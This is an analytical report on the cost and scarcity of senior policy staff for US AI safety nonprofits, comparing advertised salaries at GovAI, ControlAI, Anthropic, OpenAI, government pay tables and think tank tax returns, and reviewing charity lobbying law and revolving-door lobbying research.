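# The cost and scarcity of senior policy staff for AI safety nonprofits

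## Senior policy professionals and the nonprofits that want to hire them

AI policy is the set of laws, rules, budgets and purchases through which governments shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. In the United States, companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups all try to influence it. A small part of this field is made up of AI safety nonprofits, which are think tanks, advocacy groups and research institutes funded mostly by philanthropy and concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI, such as engineered pandemics or systems that escape human control. Many of their staff are early in their careers, and to be useful in Washington these groups want to hire people who have worked there for a long time.

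The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has offices in London and Washington, was looking for a senior policy professional in the summer of 2026. *Head of US Policy*, its job advert, says the new head will set the research agenda for a Washington team of six, recruit and supervise more researchers, build relationships with policymakers, and advise on GovAI's training programmes in the city. GovAI hopes the office will grow to dozens of people and calls the lack of a "focused lead" its "largest constraint" in getting there. The post pays $170,000 to $205,000, and GovAI may offer more if a candidate would otherwise decline.

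Recruiters often tell candidates that everything depends on them, so the phrase alone is weak evidence, but GovAI's conduct is consistent with it. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI was already hoping for new colleagues to "support and lead" its American work. *DC Chief of Staff*, a later GovAI advert with a deadline of 16 August, lists the search for the Head of US Policy among the duties of a second vacant post. This does not mean the search had failed, since the first deadline for the senior post was 6 August. GovAI's present leaders also lack the background in question. Its senior team of five came from research, economic consulting and nonprofit management, and the nearest thing to government service in their published biographies is a secondment to the UK Cabinet Office.

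### Who counts as senior

A senior policy professional is someone with roughly ten or more years in government, national security, law or politics who has held real responsibility there. This means they ran an office or a budget, negotiated the text of a bill, approved a rule or commanded a unit, and were accountable for the result. Employers look for something close to this. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, uses interviews with hiring managers to describe a composite "policy lead" who has worked directly with government, has a strong network there, and can turn technical research into memos that officials use. The description does not include a minimum number of years of experience.

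Senior policy professionals bring different knowledge and contacts depending on their earlier careers. A president or cabinet secretary chooses political appointees, who normally leave when the administration changes. Appointees know the people who set priorities, but mostly in one party, so their usefulness to an employer rises and falls with elections. Career officials stay in the civil service through several administrations and know how an agency writes a rule, awards a contract or lets a project lapse. In Congress, the equivalent is the staff director, who runs a committee's staff for its chair or senior minority member, plans hearings and negotiates the wording of legislation.

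Retired officers bring experience of command and contacts in the Pentagon. Regulatory lawyers have spent years inside an agency, or at a firm that deals with agencies, and can judge whether a proposed rule would survive in court. Lobbyists are paid to persuade officials on behalf of clients, and many of them did one of the other jobs first. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* lists Douglass Calidas as a lobbyist for that Washington advocacy group. He had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. People often move between these kinds of work. Isaac Harris commanded a Navy destroyer and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and now directs the Frontier Security Institute, a national security group that the Center for AI Safety funds. The institute's chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a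 former Acting Secretary of Commerce, according to its page *The Team*.

Job titles are a poor guide to who meets this definition. A 29-year-old "director" at a six-person nonprofit may have seven years of experience, none of it in public office. That person doesn't qualify, however able. Neither does an eminent professor who has never worked in government. The professor may understand AI very well and be asked to testify before committees, but has never had to get a memo approved by several other offices on a tight deadline. A congressional aide with fifteen years' service who never led anything is a closer case, but doesn't qualify either, because the definition requires responsibility as well as long service.

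Employers don't always require senior experience for these roles. GovAI sets no minimum experience for its Head of US Policy and will consider people who could grow into the role, so it may well hire someone who is not a senior policy professional. Other groups have hired senior professionals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, chose a policy director with 14 years of national security work in the US government, according to its *Leigh Nolan Appointed as Policy Director*.

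### Who employs them

General think tanks, such as the Brookings Institution, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, work on AI among many other subjects. They have given positions to officials between administrations for decades. Their money comes from foundations, companies, individual donors and, especially at RAND, government contracts. One advantage for someone leaving office is that former colleagues already know these institutions.

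AI safety nonprofits are smaller and newer. The employers BlueDot Impact interviewed mostly had fewer than 50 staff. Some nonprofits, like GovAI and IAPS, do research and train people, while others campaign. ControlAI, an advocacy group that began in Britain in 2023, was setting up in Washington when it advertised for policy staff in *(US) Policy Advisor*. The Frontier Security Institute gets some of its experience from outside fellows, who keep their main jobs at universities, AI companies or defence contractors and write or advise under the institute's name.

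Philanthropic funders pay for most of this work and also employ a few policy people themselves. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Zurek's review of what people in the field have published about hiring, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, who together hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Many took the job early in their careers, and Zurek reports concern about how little advocacy experience the policy grantmakers have. One grantmaker told Zurek that feedback in policy work is so slow and faint that years of advocacy teach people less than one would think about what works. If so, that weakens the case for expensive senior hires anywhere, not just at foundations. But this grantmaker had also entered the profession young, and the argument doesn't account for the contacts people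 gain through experience, which are useful even if they can't tell which of their past efforts worked.

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hire from the same pool for their policy and lobbying teams. They can offer shares on top of a salary, and charity law does not limit their lobbying. They also hire from the nonprofits. GovAI lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the employers of its 2025 fellows.

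### Charities and advocacy groups

A nonprofit's tax status partly determines what a former staff director can do for it. GovAI and most other research groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so American donors can deduct their gifts. In return, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, the charities must stay out of election campaigns and may do only limited lobbying.

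By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, which is a vague limit. Most charities can choose a numerical limit instead by filing a one-page form. The scale in Political Law Briefing (2026) and the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* allows 20 per cent of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000, and 5 per cent of everything above $1.5 million, up to a ceiling of $1 million a year. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025. A charity of that size could spend $225,000 plus 5 per cent of $10.4 million, or $745,000, on lobbying. Only a quarter of this could go on "grassroots" lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to press their legislators. A charity reaches the $1 million ceiling when it spends $17 million a year.

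A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess. One that loses its exemption because of lobbying can also owe 5 per cent of its lobbying spending, and the IRS may charge the same amount to managers who knowingly approved that spending.

These limits allow more than they seem to. In tax law, lobbying means trying to influence legislation, so publishing research, commenting on an agency's draft rule and briefing officials on how a technology works generally don't count as lobbying. Neither do most of the duties in GovAI's advert. When a senior hire asks senators to support a particular bill, the cost of those hours, including salary, counts against the allowance.

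A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) faces no such ceiling. According to the IRS, it may lobby as its only activity and take some part in election campaigns, so long as campaigning is not its primary activity. Its donors, however, cannot deduct their gifts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an organisation of this type, had spent $2.81 million on lobbying since April 2024 when it hired another outside firm in January 2026 (Legis1, 2026). That is about $1.5 million a year, more than the numerical test would allow any charity, however large. It also has a political action committee, a fund for spending on elections, which reported to the Federal Election Commission ahead of a June vote in New York (ARI PAC, 2026). A group like this can make full use of a lobbyist's or former staff director's skills, while a charity has to limit how much lobbying they do.

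A private foundation owes tax on any money it spends on its own lobbying, which is one reason foundation grants lean towards research and education.

### How a grant becomes a salary

A nonprofit that wants to add a post includes it in a budget and submits that to a funder, whose staff judge the plan and the people. If they approve, the funder commits a sum for a fixed period. Some grants are for a named project, and others support the whole organisation, so its director can move money between posts. The nonprofit pays the salary monthly, along with payroll taxes, insurance and pension contributions, and applies for renewal before the money runs out.

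According to its accounts, GovAI spent almost twice as much in 2025 as in 2024. About 60 per cent of the 2025 total, or $7.1 million, went on staff, including researchers, managers, operations staff and short-term fellows. Another 20 per cent went on premises and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out a London office, and the rest went on contractors, events and travel. GovAI's donors included Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and many individuals.

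As a rule of thumb, grants in this field run for one to three years. New ventures may get less. GovAI, for example, offers people who want to found a new project one year of support and $150,000 in seed money from partner funders. So a nonprofit may hire someone on a permanent contract with only two years of pay in sight, which may deter a career official with a secure post and a mortgage. The risk grows when one funder dominates, and Zurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in AI safety.

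Junior people usually enter the field through a fellowship, a paid or subsidised placement of a few months in which they do a supervised project and meet people who work in the field. GovAI's fellowship lasts three months. In 2025 it drew 18,000 applications and took 81 people, about one in 220, according to GovAI's annual report, though the director's letter in the same report gives 74. About 60 per cent of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year afterwards. Some go on to a one-year post as a research scholar at GovAI, and in 2025 three former scholars moved into more permanent jobs there. Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships across the field that prepare people for policy work, and guesses that several hundred people finish them each year.

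This ladder can turn a bright graduate into a competent policy researcher within two years, but it cannot give them ten years of experience in government, and few programmes aim at people who already have it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a forecast by the fieldbuilding groups Kairos and Constellation of about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only around 300 fellows of any other sort. GovAI has begun to adjust by opening a track in its 2026 London fellowship for people with experience in policy, advocacy or communications. It also planned an evening course for the autumn, the *U.S. AI Policy Program*, which takes about five hours a week, so a congressional aide could take it without resigning.

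### How many people work in the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the best recent count. It estimates that non-technical AI safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, had about 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations worldwide as of September 2025, up from 100 people in 2022. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on AI safety.

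That total is too broad for this purpose. McAleese's published table, which covers 45 of the organisations and 489 people, includes 85 people at three government bodies and 20 at OpenAI and DeepMind. Excluding them leaves 384. The table also has errors in both directions. It lists ten staff at a Chinese association that has none, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a contractor's notes from mapping the field for the training programme MATS. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre, where an academic commented that perhaps a quarter of the work concerned advanced AI. It omits IAPS, as well as Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had 34 employees when the contractor checked in spring 2026.

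A fair estimate is therefore that the nonprofits and university centres employed roughly 400 people in late 2025, in all kinds of jobs. GovAI's entry of 40, for example, is its whole staff, of whom 17 were on the research team. Zurek looked for a newer figure in April 2026 and found no reliable one. The 80,000 Hours total of over a thousand for the entire field is based on McAleese's work, so it is not an independent check. Nobody has counted how many of the 400 are senior policy professionals.

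A few dozen experienced recruits would be a large addition to a field this small. Whether the nonprofits should try to hire them depends on how much they would cost, how many would come, and what else the money could buy.

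## What each kind of employer pays

Evidence on pay comes from job adverts, government pay tables and the tax returns that American nonprofits have to make public. An advert usually gives the base salary, which is yearly cash pay before bonus, shares and benefits. A tax return comes closer to total compensation, which adds those to base salary. Neither gives the full cost of a hire, because the employer also pays for payroll taxes, recruitment, office space and support.

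### Adverts, pay tables and tax returns

The lowest-paid of these jobs are open to people in mid-career or earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy group, requires at least six years' experience for its *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Policy*. The contract runs for one year, and FAS will extend it only if it has the funding. ControlAI will consider early-career or experienced people for its *(Senior) Policy Advisor* (2026). The job mostly involves getting meetings with congressional offices and persuading them that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. The pay range is $90,000 to $160,000, and ControlAI expects most recruits to start in the lower half. In April 2025 it advertised similar work at $100,000 to $150,000.

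GovAI's two vacant Washington posts pay more. Both salary ranges go up to $205,000, but the chief of staff's starts $22,000 lower than the Head of US Policy's. On top of salary, GovAI pays 10 per cent into a 401(k) retirement account and gives staff a childcare budget of $6,500.

Coefficient Giving, which funds GovAI, pays its own policy staff more than GovAI offers. For the senior post in *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, it looked for ten or more years' experience and a record of changing federal policy from inside the executive branch, Congress or a group that worked closely with them. The job involved building coalitions, advising colleagues and directing some grants. Less than a year later, in *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving was recruiting grantmakers for a new Washington team and would consider anyone from early-career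 to very senior. It sets a single salary for each grade and adds a retirement contribution of $23,000 to $24,500, whether or not the employee saves anything.

Among the AI companies, Anthropic has the narrowest requirements. Its *National Security Policy Lead* must have at least ten years in national security and a clearance for the most sensitive intelligence, either current or held within the past two years. Few people outside government and its contractors have such a clearance. Anthropic's *National Security Policy Lead, Cyber* has the same salary range, but Anthropic prefers ten years' experience for that job and does not require it. OpenAI wants ten years in homeland security or a related field for its *National Security Lead, State and Local Government, Global Affairs*, who deals with state and city officials more than with Congress.

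The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, publishes the government's top pay scales each year. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) covers the president's senior appointees, with cabinet secretaries at Level I and assistant secretaries at Level IV. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-ES* (2026) covers the Senior Executive Service, the managers just below them, most of whom are career officials.

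Nonprofits report the pay of their officers and best-paid staff to the IRS on Form 990. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* gives the main figures from the 2024 return of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. ProPublica also has a return from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. Lucido Data's *Center for AI Safety Inc* breaks down pay at that San Francisco nonprofit, and Lucido Data has a similar breakdown for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), one of the larger national security think tanks in Washington.

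| Employer and post | Yearly pay | What the figure covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAS, senior manager | $110,000–$135,000 | Salary; one-year contract | FAS, 2025 or 2026 |
| ControlAI, (senior) policy advisor | $90,000–$160,000 | Salary; most start at $125,000 or less | ControlAI, May 2026 |
| GovAI, DC chief of staff | $148,000–$205,000 | Salary, negotiable; 10% retirement contribution extra | GovAI, July 2026 |
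| GovAI, Head of US Policy | $170,000–$205,000 | Salary, negotiable; 10% retirement contribution extra | GovAI, July 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, senior policy advisor | $201,678 | Salary; $23,000 retirement contribution extra | Coefficient Giving, October 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, program officer | $255,500 | Salary; $24,500 retirement contribution extra | Coefficient Giving, August 2026 |
| OpenAI, national security lead for states and cities | $201,600–$325,000 | Salary; shares extra | OpenAI, June 2026 |
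| Anthropic, national security policy lead | $295,000–$345,000 | Salary | Anthropic, February 2026 |
| US government, Senior Executive Service | $151,661–$228,000 | Salary | OPM, January 2026 |
| US government, senior appointees | $184,900–$253,100 | Salary, before any pay freeze | OPM, January 2026 |
| METR, member of policy staff | $251,679 | Pay from METR and a related organisation | ProPublica, 2024 |
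| Center for AI Safety, policy lead | $213,000 | Reported compensation | Lucido Data, 2024 |
| Atlantic Council, heads of programmes | $281,250–$320,308 | Reported compensation | ProPublica, recent year |
| CSIS, senior vice presidents | $357,000–$390,000 | Reported compensation | Lucido Data, 2023 |

### The gap between GovAI and Anthropic

The midpoint of GovAI's salary range is $187,500 a year and the midpoint of Anthropic's is $320,000, a difference of $132,500 and a ratio of 1.7. The ratio is similar at the bottom of the two ranges (1.74) and at the top (1.68). Anthropic's lowest salary is $90,000 above GovAI's highest.

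The pay gap depends more on which employers one compares. OpenAI's midpoint is $263,300, or 1.4 times GovAI's, and its range starts just below the top of GovAI's. The Anthropic figure is 2.6 times ControlAI's midpoint of $125,000, 1.6 times the figure for Coefficient Giving's senior policy advisor, and only 1.25 times the figure for a Coefficient Giving program officer. So a former official who wants to work on AI risk for a philanthropic employer can get much closer to company pay at a grantmaker than at a group that receives grants.

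Benefits narrow the gap a little. GovAI's retirement contribution is worth $18,750 at the midpoint, which brings its figure to $206,250. Even if Anthropic contributed nothing to retirement, which is unlikely, its figure would still be 1.55 times GovAI's.

Shares widen the pay gap, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives their value in its job adverts. OpenAI promises equity, and Anthropic mentions it only in offering to match employees' donations of it. If the shares that an employee receives each year are worth a fraction *e* of salary, the ratio rises from 1.7 to 1.7 × (1 + *e*). The ratio is 2.1 if the shares are worth a quarter of salary ($80,000 at Anthropic's midpoint), 2.6 if they are worth half, and 3.4 if they are worth as much as the salary.

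A cautious person would value the shares below their face value. The price can fall, and companies usually hand over shares in instalments, so someone who leaves early gets only part of the grant. A candidate who values a dollar of shares at 50 cents and expects a grant worth half of salary should use the ratio of 2.1. That might describe a career official with a mortgage and no experience of technology companies. Someone who expects Anthropic to keep growing quickly would use a much higher figure.

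The two jobs also differ. GovAI's post is more senior in that its head runs a team, while Anthropic's lead joins one and designs and argues for the company's positions. But Anthropic's requirements are stricter. GovAI would probably have to offer a candidate who met them at least the top of its range, $205,000, and Anthropic's $320,000 is 1.56 times that. The salary gap for someone both employers want may therefore be slightly smaller than the midpoints suggest.

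### Compared with government

Many candidates for these jobs have never earned a company salary, so their last government post is the more natural comparison. GovAI's pay compares much better with government pay. Its ceiling of $205,000 is above the $197,200 that OPM lists for Level IV, the level of most assistant secretaries. Members of the Senior Executive Service earn at least $151,661, and at most $228,000 in agencies whose appraisal system OPM has certified and $209,600 elsewhere. An executive earning $228,000 who took GovAI's midpoint of $187,500 would lose $40,500, or 18 per cent. Executives who earn less than that midpoint would get a raise.

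Some political appointees earn less than OPM's table implies because Congress has frozen their pay. Hinton's *Updated Guidance*, a memo from OPM to the agencies, says the latest freeze ends on 30 January 2026 and that what follows is up to Congress. A nonprofit's offer would therefore be even more attractive to these appointees.

Anthropic's range starts above all of these scales, at $41,900 more than the $253,100 rate for a cabinet secretary. So when AI safety nonprofits say that senior people are expensive, they are talking mainly about what companies will pay. The better-paying nonprofits are already competitive with public service pay, although ControlAI and FAS are not. Most of ControlAI's recruits start on less than the lowest salary in the Senior Executive Service.

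European governments compete with the same employers but have less money. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI law, was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries are worth more than they appear, but the office had still not found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Pay was not the only obstacle, since the office can hire only EU citizens and takes months to recruit, during which applicants accept other jobs. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, can pay more than the civil service normally does and can hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. It had about 250 staff by August 2025, and at least two people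 had left the EU AI Office for it that year. Much of this concerns technical experts, so it is weaker evidence about former officials, but a European with AI policy experience might work at either body instead of a nonprofit.

### Compared with other nonprofits

General think tanks pay some of their senior staff as much as AI companies do, at least in cash. According to ProPublica, the programme heads on the Atlantic Council's tax return earned between $281,250 and $320,308, plus roughly $19,000 to $32,000 in other compensation. An executive vice president there earned $369,974, and the chief executive $662,808. At CSIS, Lucido Data puts one senior vice president at $357,000, another at $390,000 and the executive vice president at $489,000. A senior vice president at CSIS earned more in 2023 than the top of the range Anthropic was offering in 2026. Any legal limits on charity pay evidently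 allow much more than GovAI offers.

These figures overstate what think tanks pay for jobs comparable to those at AI safety nonprofits. Think tanks have to name only their officers and best-paid employees on Form 990, so a typical senior fellow will earn less than anyone on the list. The organisations are also much bigger. Brookings spent $102.3 million in the year to June 2024, according to ProPublica, more than eight times what GovAI spent in 2025. The head of a large programme may manage more people than an entire AI safety nonprofit employs, and often has to raise the money to pay them.

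By 2024, AI safety nonprofits closer to GovAI's size had already paid more than GovAI's range. METR, which spent $8.2 million that year, paid one member of its policy staff $167,556, and a related organisation paid the same person $84,123, according to ProPublica. The total of $251,679 was slightly more than the combined pay of the person listed as METR's chief technology officer and chief executive. At the Center for AI Safety, the policy lead earned $213,000 and the executive director $321,000, according to Lucido Data. More recently, the center's job listing *Chief of Staff* offered $220,000 to $345,000, and the top of that range matches Anthropic's. The chief of staff coordinates operations and supports the executives, so the job is a poor match for policy work, but the listing shows that a nonprofit in this field can offer a company-sized salary.

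Location can explain only part of this. METR and the Center for AI Safety both developed in the San Francisco area, where wages are high, but Coefficient Giving offers a program officer who works remotely a baseline of $261,898, including the retirement contribution, and adjusts pay upwards for staff in both the Bay Area and Washington. An employer that follows the same principle would have no reason to pay its Washington staff at ordinary rates.

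The 2024 figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that these nonprofits have different pay policies. METR pays several of its technical staff more than $200,000, and it pays its policy staff on roughly the same scale. GovAI grew out of a university research group, and its pay may still reflect that. Tax returns can't confirm this explanation, but if it is right, GovAI could raise its pay range without departing from practice elsewhere in the field.

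### Offers, refusals and other missing facts

This evidence includes neither refused offers nor final salaries. If a former deputy assistant secretary turned down $240,000 from GovAI, the public record would contain only the advertised range. Final salaries can fall anywhere in that range or outside it. ControlAI warns candidates that most will start low in its range, whereas GovAI is prepared to go above its own. At Anthropic and OpenAI, an exceptional former official may well negotiate pay outside the range. The adverts are therefore the least reliable guide to pay for the people nonprofits and companies compete hardest to hire.

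Tax returns record what nonprofits actually paid, but nonprofits file them months after their financial year ends, so in December 2026 the newest figures for most of these groups describe 2024. The company adverts in the table are from 2026, and the two-year gap could matter because OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring for several such posts. ControlAI raised the top of its range by 7 per cent between its two adverts, about a year apart.

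Tax returns are also easy to misread. Reading only the first column of METR's return would understate the policy staffer's pay by a third. Part-year salaries are even more misleading, because they can make a senior job look junior. Cause IQ reports that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, paid its director $80,208 in 2023, but the fund only formed that July. The yearly rate was about $160,000 if the director was on the payroll from July 1, and higher if the job started later.

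Some benefits are not part of salary. American lawyers often graduate with large student debts, and a federal program cancels the remaining balance for people who make ten years of payments while working for government or a charity. Someone with eight years in a federal agency could normally complete the ten years at GovAI, which is a charity. Coefficient Giving employs most of its American staff through a company that is not a charity, and it warns applicants that they will probably be ineligible. Years at an AI company would not count. For a former official with $150,000 of debt and two years left, forgiveness could be worth more than the difference in salary between GovAI and Coefficient Giving.

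### Why firms pay for former officials

Lobbying and advisory firms are the other big employers of former officials, and their pay is harder to find. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires firms to report what each client pays and which lobbyists work on the account, but not what the lobbyists earn. Individual cases come out mostly through scandal. d’Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, recall that Freddie Mac, a large mortgage company, paid Newt Gingrich's consulting firm $25,000 a month. That is $300,000 a year from a single client, but it went to the firm rather than to Gingrich himself, and few senior policy professionals could charge anything close to what a former Speaker of the House can.

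The revenue reports do let economists work out what clients are paying for. Lobbyists usually say it is their knowledge of policy and of how Congress works, while critics say it is their access to former bosses. The two are hard to separate because able staff tend to acquire both. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates them by tracking the half-yearly revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress as that politician left office. When a senator retires, a former aide loses a contact in the Senate but still knows as much about health policy or procurement.

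When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for that senator fell by 24 per cent on average. In *The Power of K Street*, their summary for general readers, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen put the loss at $177,000 a year for the typical lobbyist's practice and found that it lasted at least three years. Former Senate aides lost more than former House aides, and the loss was larger when the politician was more senior or had sat on a powerful committee, such as the ones that write tax law or divide up federal spending.

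Former aides' revenue dropped sharply when their senator left and had not been sliding beforehand, so the drop can't be explained by weak politicians attracting weak staff whose business was already in decline. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes a further check from the paper, a separate analysis of a small group of senators who left unexpectedly. Their former aides' revenue fell just as sharply, although nobody could have planned around the date.

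Those checks are strong evidence that clients pay for connections, but the amount is less certain. If $177,000 is 24 per cent of a typical practice, the practice brought in about $740,000 a year. A lobbyist earns less than that. Cato Institute's *Economists can actually measure the value of insider connections* notes that several lobbyists often share a contract, so the revenue per person is lower than it looks, and the firm takes its share before paying salaries.

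The remaining 76 per cent doesn't come from expertise alone. A former aide will know dozens of other people in Congress, many of whom stay when one senator leaves, and existing clients may renew a contract out of habit. This suggests that 24 per cent underestimates what all of a lobbyist's connections are worth. A smaller error pushes the estimate up. Some of what an aide knows is about one office, such as which arguments move the senator and whom the senator trusts. That knowledge loses its use when the senator leaves, and the economists count this as the loss of a connection.

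*The revolving door* (Draca, 2012) also contains no direct evidence that the lobbying benefits clients, as Draca acknowledges. Draca infers a benefit from clients' eagerness to pay, which is reasonable, but they may be overpaying. The study's subjects were former congressional aides who sold their services to many clients. A retired general or a Commerce Department lawyer might have a different mix of knowledge and contacts to sell.

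Newer research supports the main finding. Egerod and McCrain (2023), in *Lobbyists into Government*, studied the reverse move, in which a lobbyist leaves a firm for a government job and the firm gains a connection. They found 815 such people between 2001 and 2020. They argued that the standard statistical methods in this literature can give biased answers because a connection is worth more in some political years than in others, so they compared each firm only with similar firms that had the same history of connections. Revenue at the newly connected firms rose by 36 per cent, or about $320,000 a year. The firms charged their existing clients more but did not win more clients.

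The gain was about 40 per cent when the lobbyist went to Congress and about 20 per cent when the lobbyist went to an executive agency. If the same holds for people leaving government, private firms would probably bid less for a former agency official than for a former Senate aide, and a nonprofit that mostly needs to understand the Commerce Department would face less competition. This is a guess from indirect evidence, since the firms in the study were losing employees to government, not hiring from it.

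Firms also gain revenue from former officials who don't register as lobbyists. D'Este and colleagues found that a firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20 per cent when people who had worked in Congress joined it in unregistered roles such as policy adviser. Unregistered recruits without a background in Congress had no comparable effect. Nonprofits may therefore have to compete with these firms even for a former staff director who dislikes the idea of lobbying.

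A lobbying firm can pay highly for connections because it charges clients for them. If a new connection brings in $320,000 a year, the firm can pay the hire much of that and still profit. A nonprofit that hires the same person gets no extra revenue and must cover the whole salary from a grant. If it is a charity, it can use the person's contacts to push for legislation only within its lobbying allowance. Part of a former Senate aide's market salary therefore pays for connections that a research group like GovAI can't fully use.

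The cost of hiring an aide also changes over time. Draca points out that a connection lasts only while the politician is in office, so an aide has a reason to leave and make money from it before the senator goes. Nonprofits will find the aide most expensive then. After the senator leaves, the former aide's revenue drops by about a quarter, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that such people are then more likely to quit lobbying altogether. They still know how a bill gets through committee, so a nonprofit that wanted that knowledge more than the access could recruit among them for less than it would have paid a few years earlier, though none of these studies followed where they went next.

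## Why nonprofits pay less

Lobbying firms can pay more for former officials because they can charge clients for the officials' contacts. That doesn't explain the differences among nonprofits, such as why METR pays policy staff more than GovAI does, or why both pay less than Brookings. Nonprofit staff may accept less to do work they value, and funders and boards may prefer modest salaries. The law may also limit what a charity can pay. Nonprofits have no shares to offer and often can't promise a job beyond the next grant.

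### The mission discount

The mission discount is the pay a person gives up to do work they value. The most they would give up depends on their reservation wage, the lowest pay at which they would accept a given job. Suppose Anthropic offers a former official $320,000, and the official's reservation wage at GovAI is $240,000. The official would give up at most $80,000, or 25 per cent. If GovAI pays $260,000, the official gives up only $60,000. Pay records therefore understate what people who took nonprofit jobs would have given up, and they omit people who refused such jobs.

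*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) provides one of the cleaner measurements of the pay people give up for work they value. It compared the job offers of postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several. Among offers to the same person, jobs that allowed publishing paid less than jobs that didn't. Comparing offers across different people hid this discount, because abler scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, put the discount for jobs that allow publishing at roughly 20 per cent.

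Wanting to publish isn't quite the same as believing in a mission, though. A scientist with a record of papers can return to a university later, so part of the 20 per cent discount may be an investment in a career. A former official might similarly accept less at a think tank to stay visible until the next administration. The discount also differs from person to person. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral students in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some were unwilling to give up publishing, but the amount of salary students would sacrifice for it varied widely.

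The measured pay discount for nonprofit work in general is small. *Nonprofit earnings and sectoral employment in the United States since 1994* (2024), a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, uses national surveys of at least 130,000 workers a year. Nonprofit workers earned 5 to 13 per cent more than company workers between 1994 and 2022, largely because they had more education and more often worked in professional jobs. They earned 4 to 7 per cent less than company workers with similar characteristics. Such comparisons can adjust for schooling and age, but not for ability that a survey doesn't record.

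*Is Compassion a Good Career Move?* (Johnston and Johnston, 2020) controlled for differences in ability by following people who changed jobs. It used tax records for all Florida workers from 2003 to 2012, which include about 178,000 moves between companies and nonprofits. The study compared people who left a company for a nonprofit with people who left one company for another, using each person's earlier pay as the baseline. Nonprofit workers earned 5.5 per cent less overall. About four fifths of that gap came from differences between the workers, as those at nonprofits would also have earned less at companies. Working for a nonprofit itself reduced pay by only about 1 per cent.

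Workers at the 95th percentile of earnings took a 10 per cent pay cut when they moved to a nonprofit, while the lowest-paid earned slightly more there. Lawyers who moved to nonprofit legal employers lost 13 or 17 per cent, depending on the method, but people who joined social advocacy groups lost only 2 per cent. The Florida records don't include working hours or benefits, so some people may have accepted lower pay for an easier job. The figures also cover only people who accepted the new salary, so they are a poor guide to what it would take to attract people who stayed at companies.

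GovAI's midpoint is 41 per cent below Anthropic's, about twice the largest of these estimates. A 20 per cent cut from Anthropic's midpoint would leave $256,000, still $51,000 above the top of GovAI's range. Averages are a poor guide to unusual people, so someone who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone might accept a much bigger cut. But they might also think that a policy job at Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company, does as much good as one at GovAI, and so see no reason to accept any cut.

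A nonprofit can also pay less only if enough qualified people will accept less, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics article points out. Suppose ten former officials would take a 40 per cent cut to work on AI risk. A single think tank that needs three of them can offer that reduced salary. If the whole field wants thirty, it must also recruit twenty people who would accept only a smaller cut or none, and pay them more. Salaries that attracted the first few senior hires may therefore be too low to attract the next few dozen.

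### What the law allows

American law requires a charity's pay to be "reasonable", which means roughly what similar organisations would pay for similar work. A board can protect itself by following the three steps in the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption*: members without a conflict of interest approve the pay in advance, rely on data about comparable pay, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS then presumes the pay is reasonable unless it can produce strong evidence against the board's data. Skipping these steps isn't illegal, but the IRS will then judge the salary on all the circumstances.

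Charity boards have a wide choice of pay data to use for comparison. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a board may use what similar organisations, whether nonprofits or companies, pay for equivalent jobs, as well as independent pay surveys and written offers from similar institutions that want the same person. A charity with receipts below $1 million a year needs data from only three comparable organisations. In one example in the regulation, a theatre's board got its figures by telephoning three other theatres. Bigger charities have to be more careful. For instance, a university can't justify its president's pay with a national survey that doesn't separate institutions by size.

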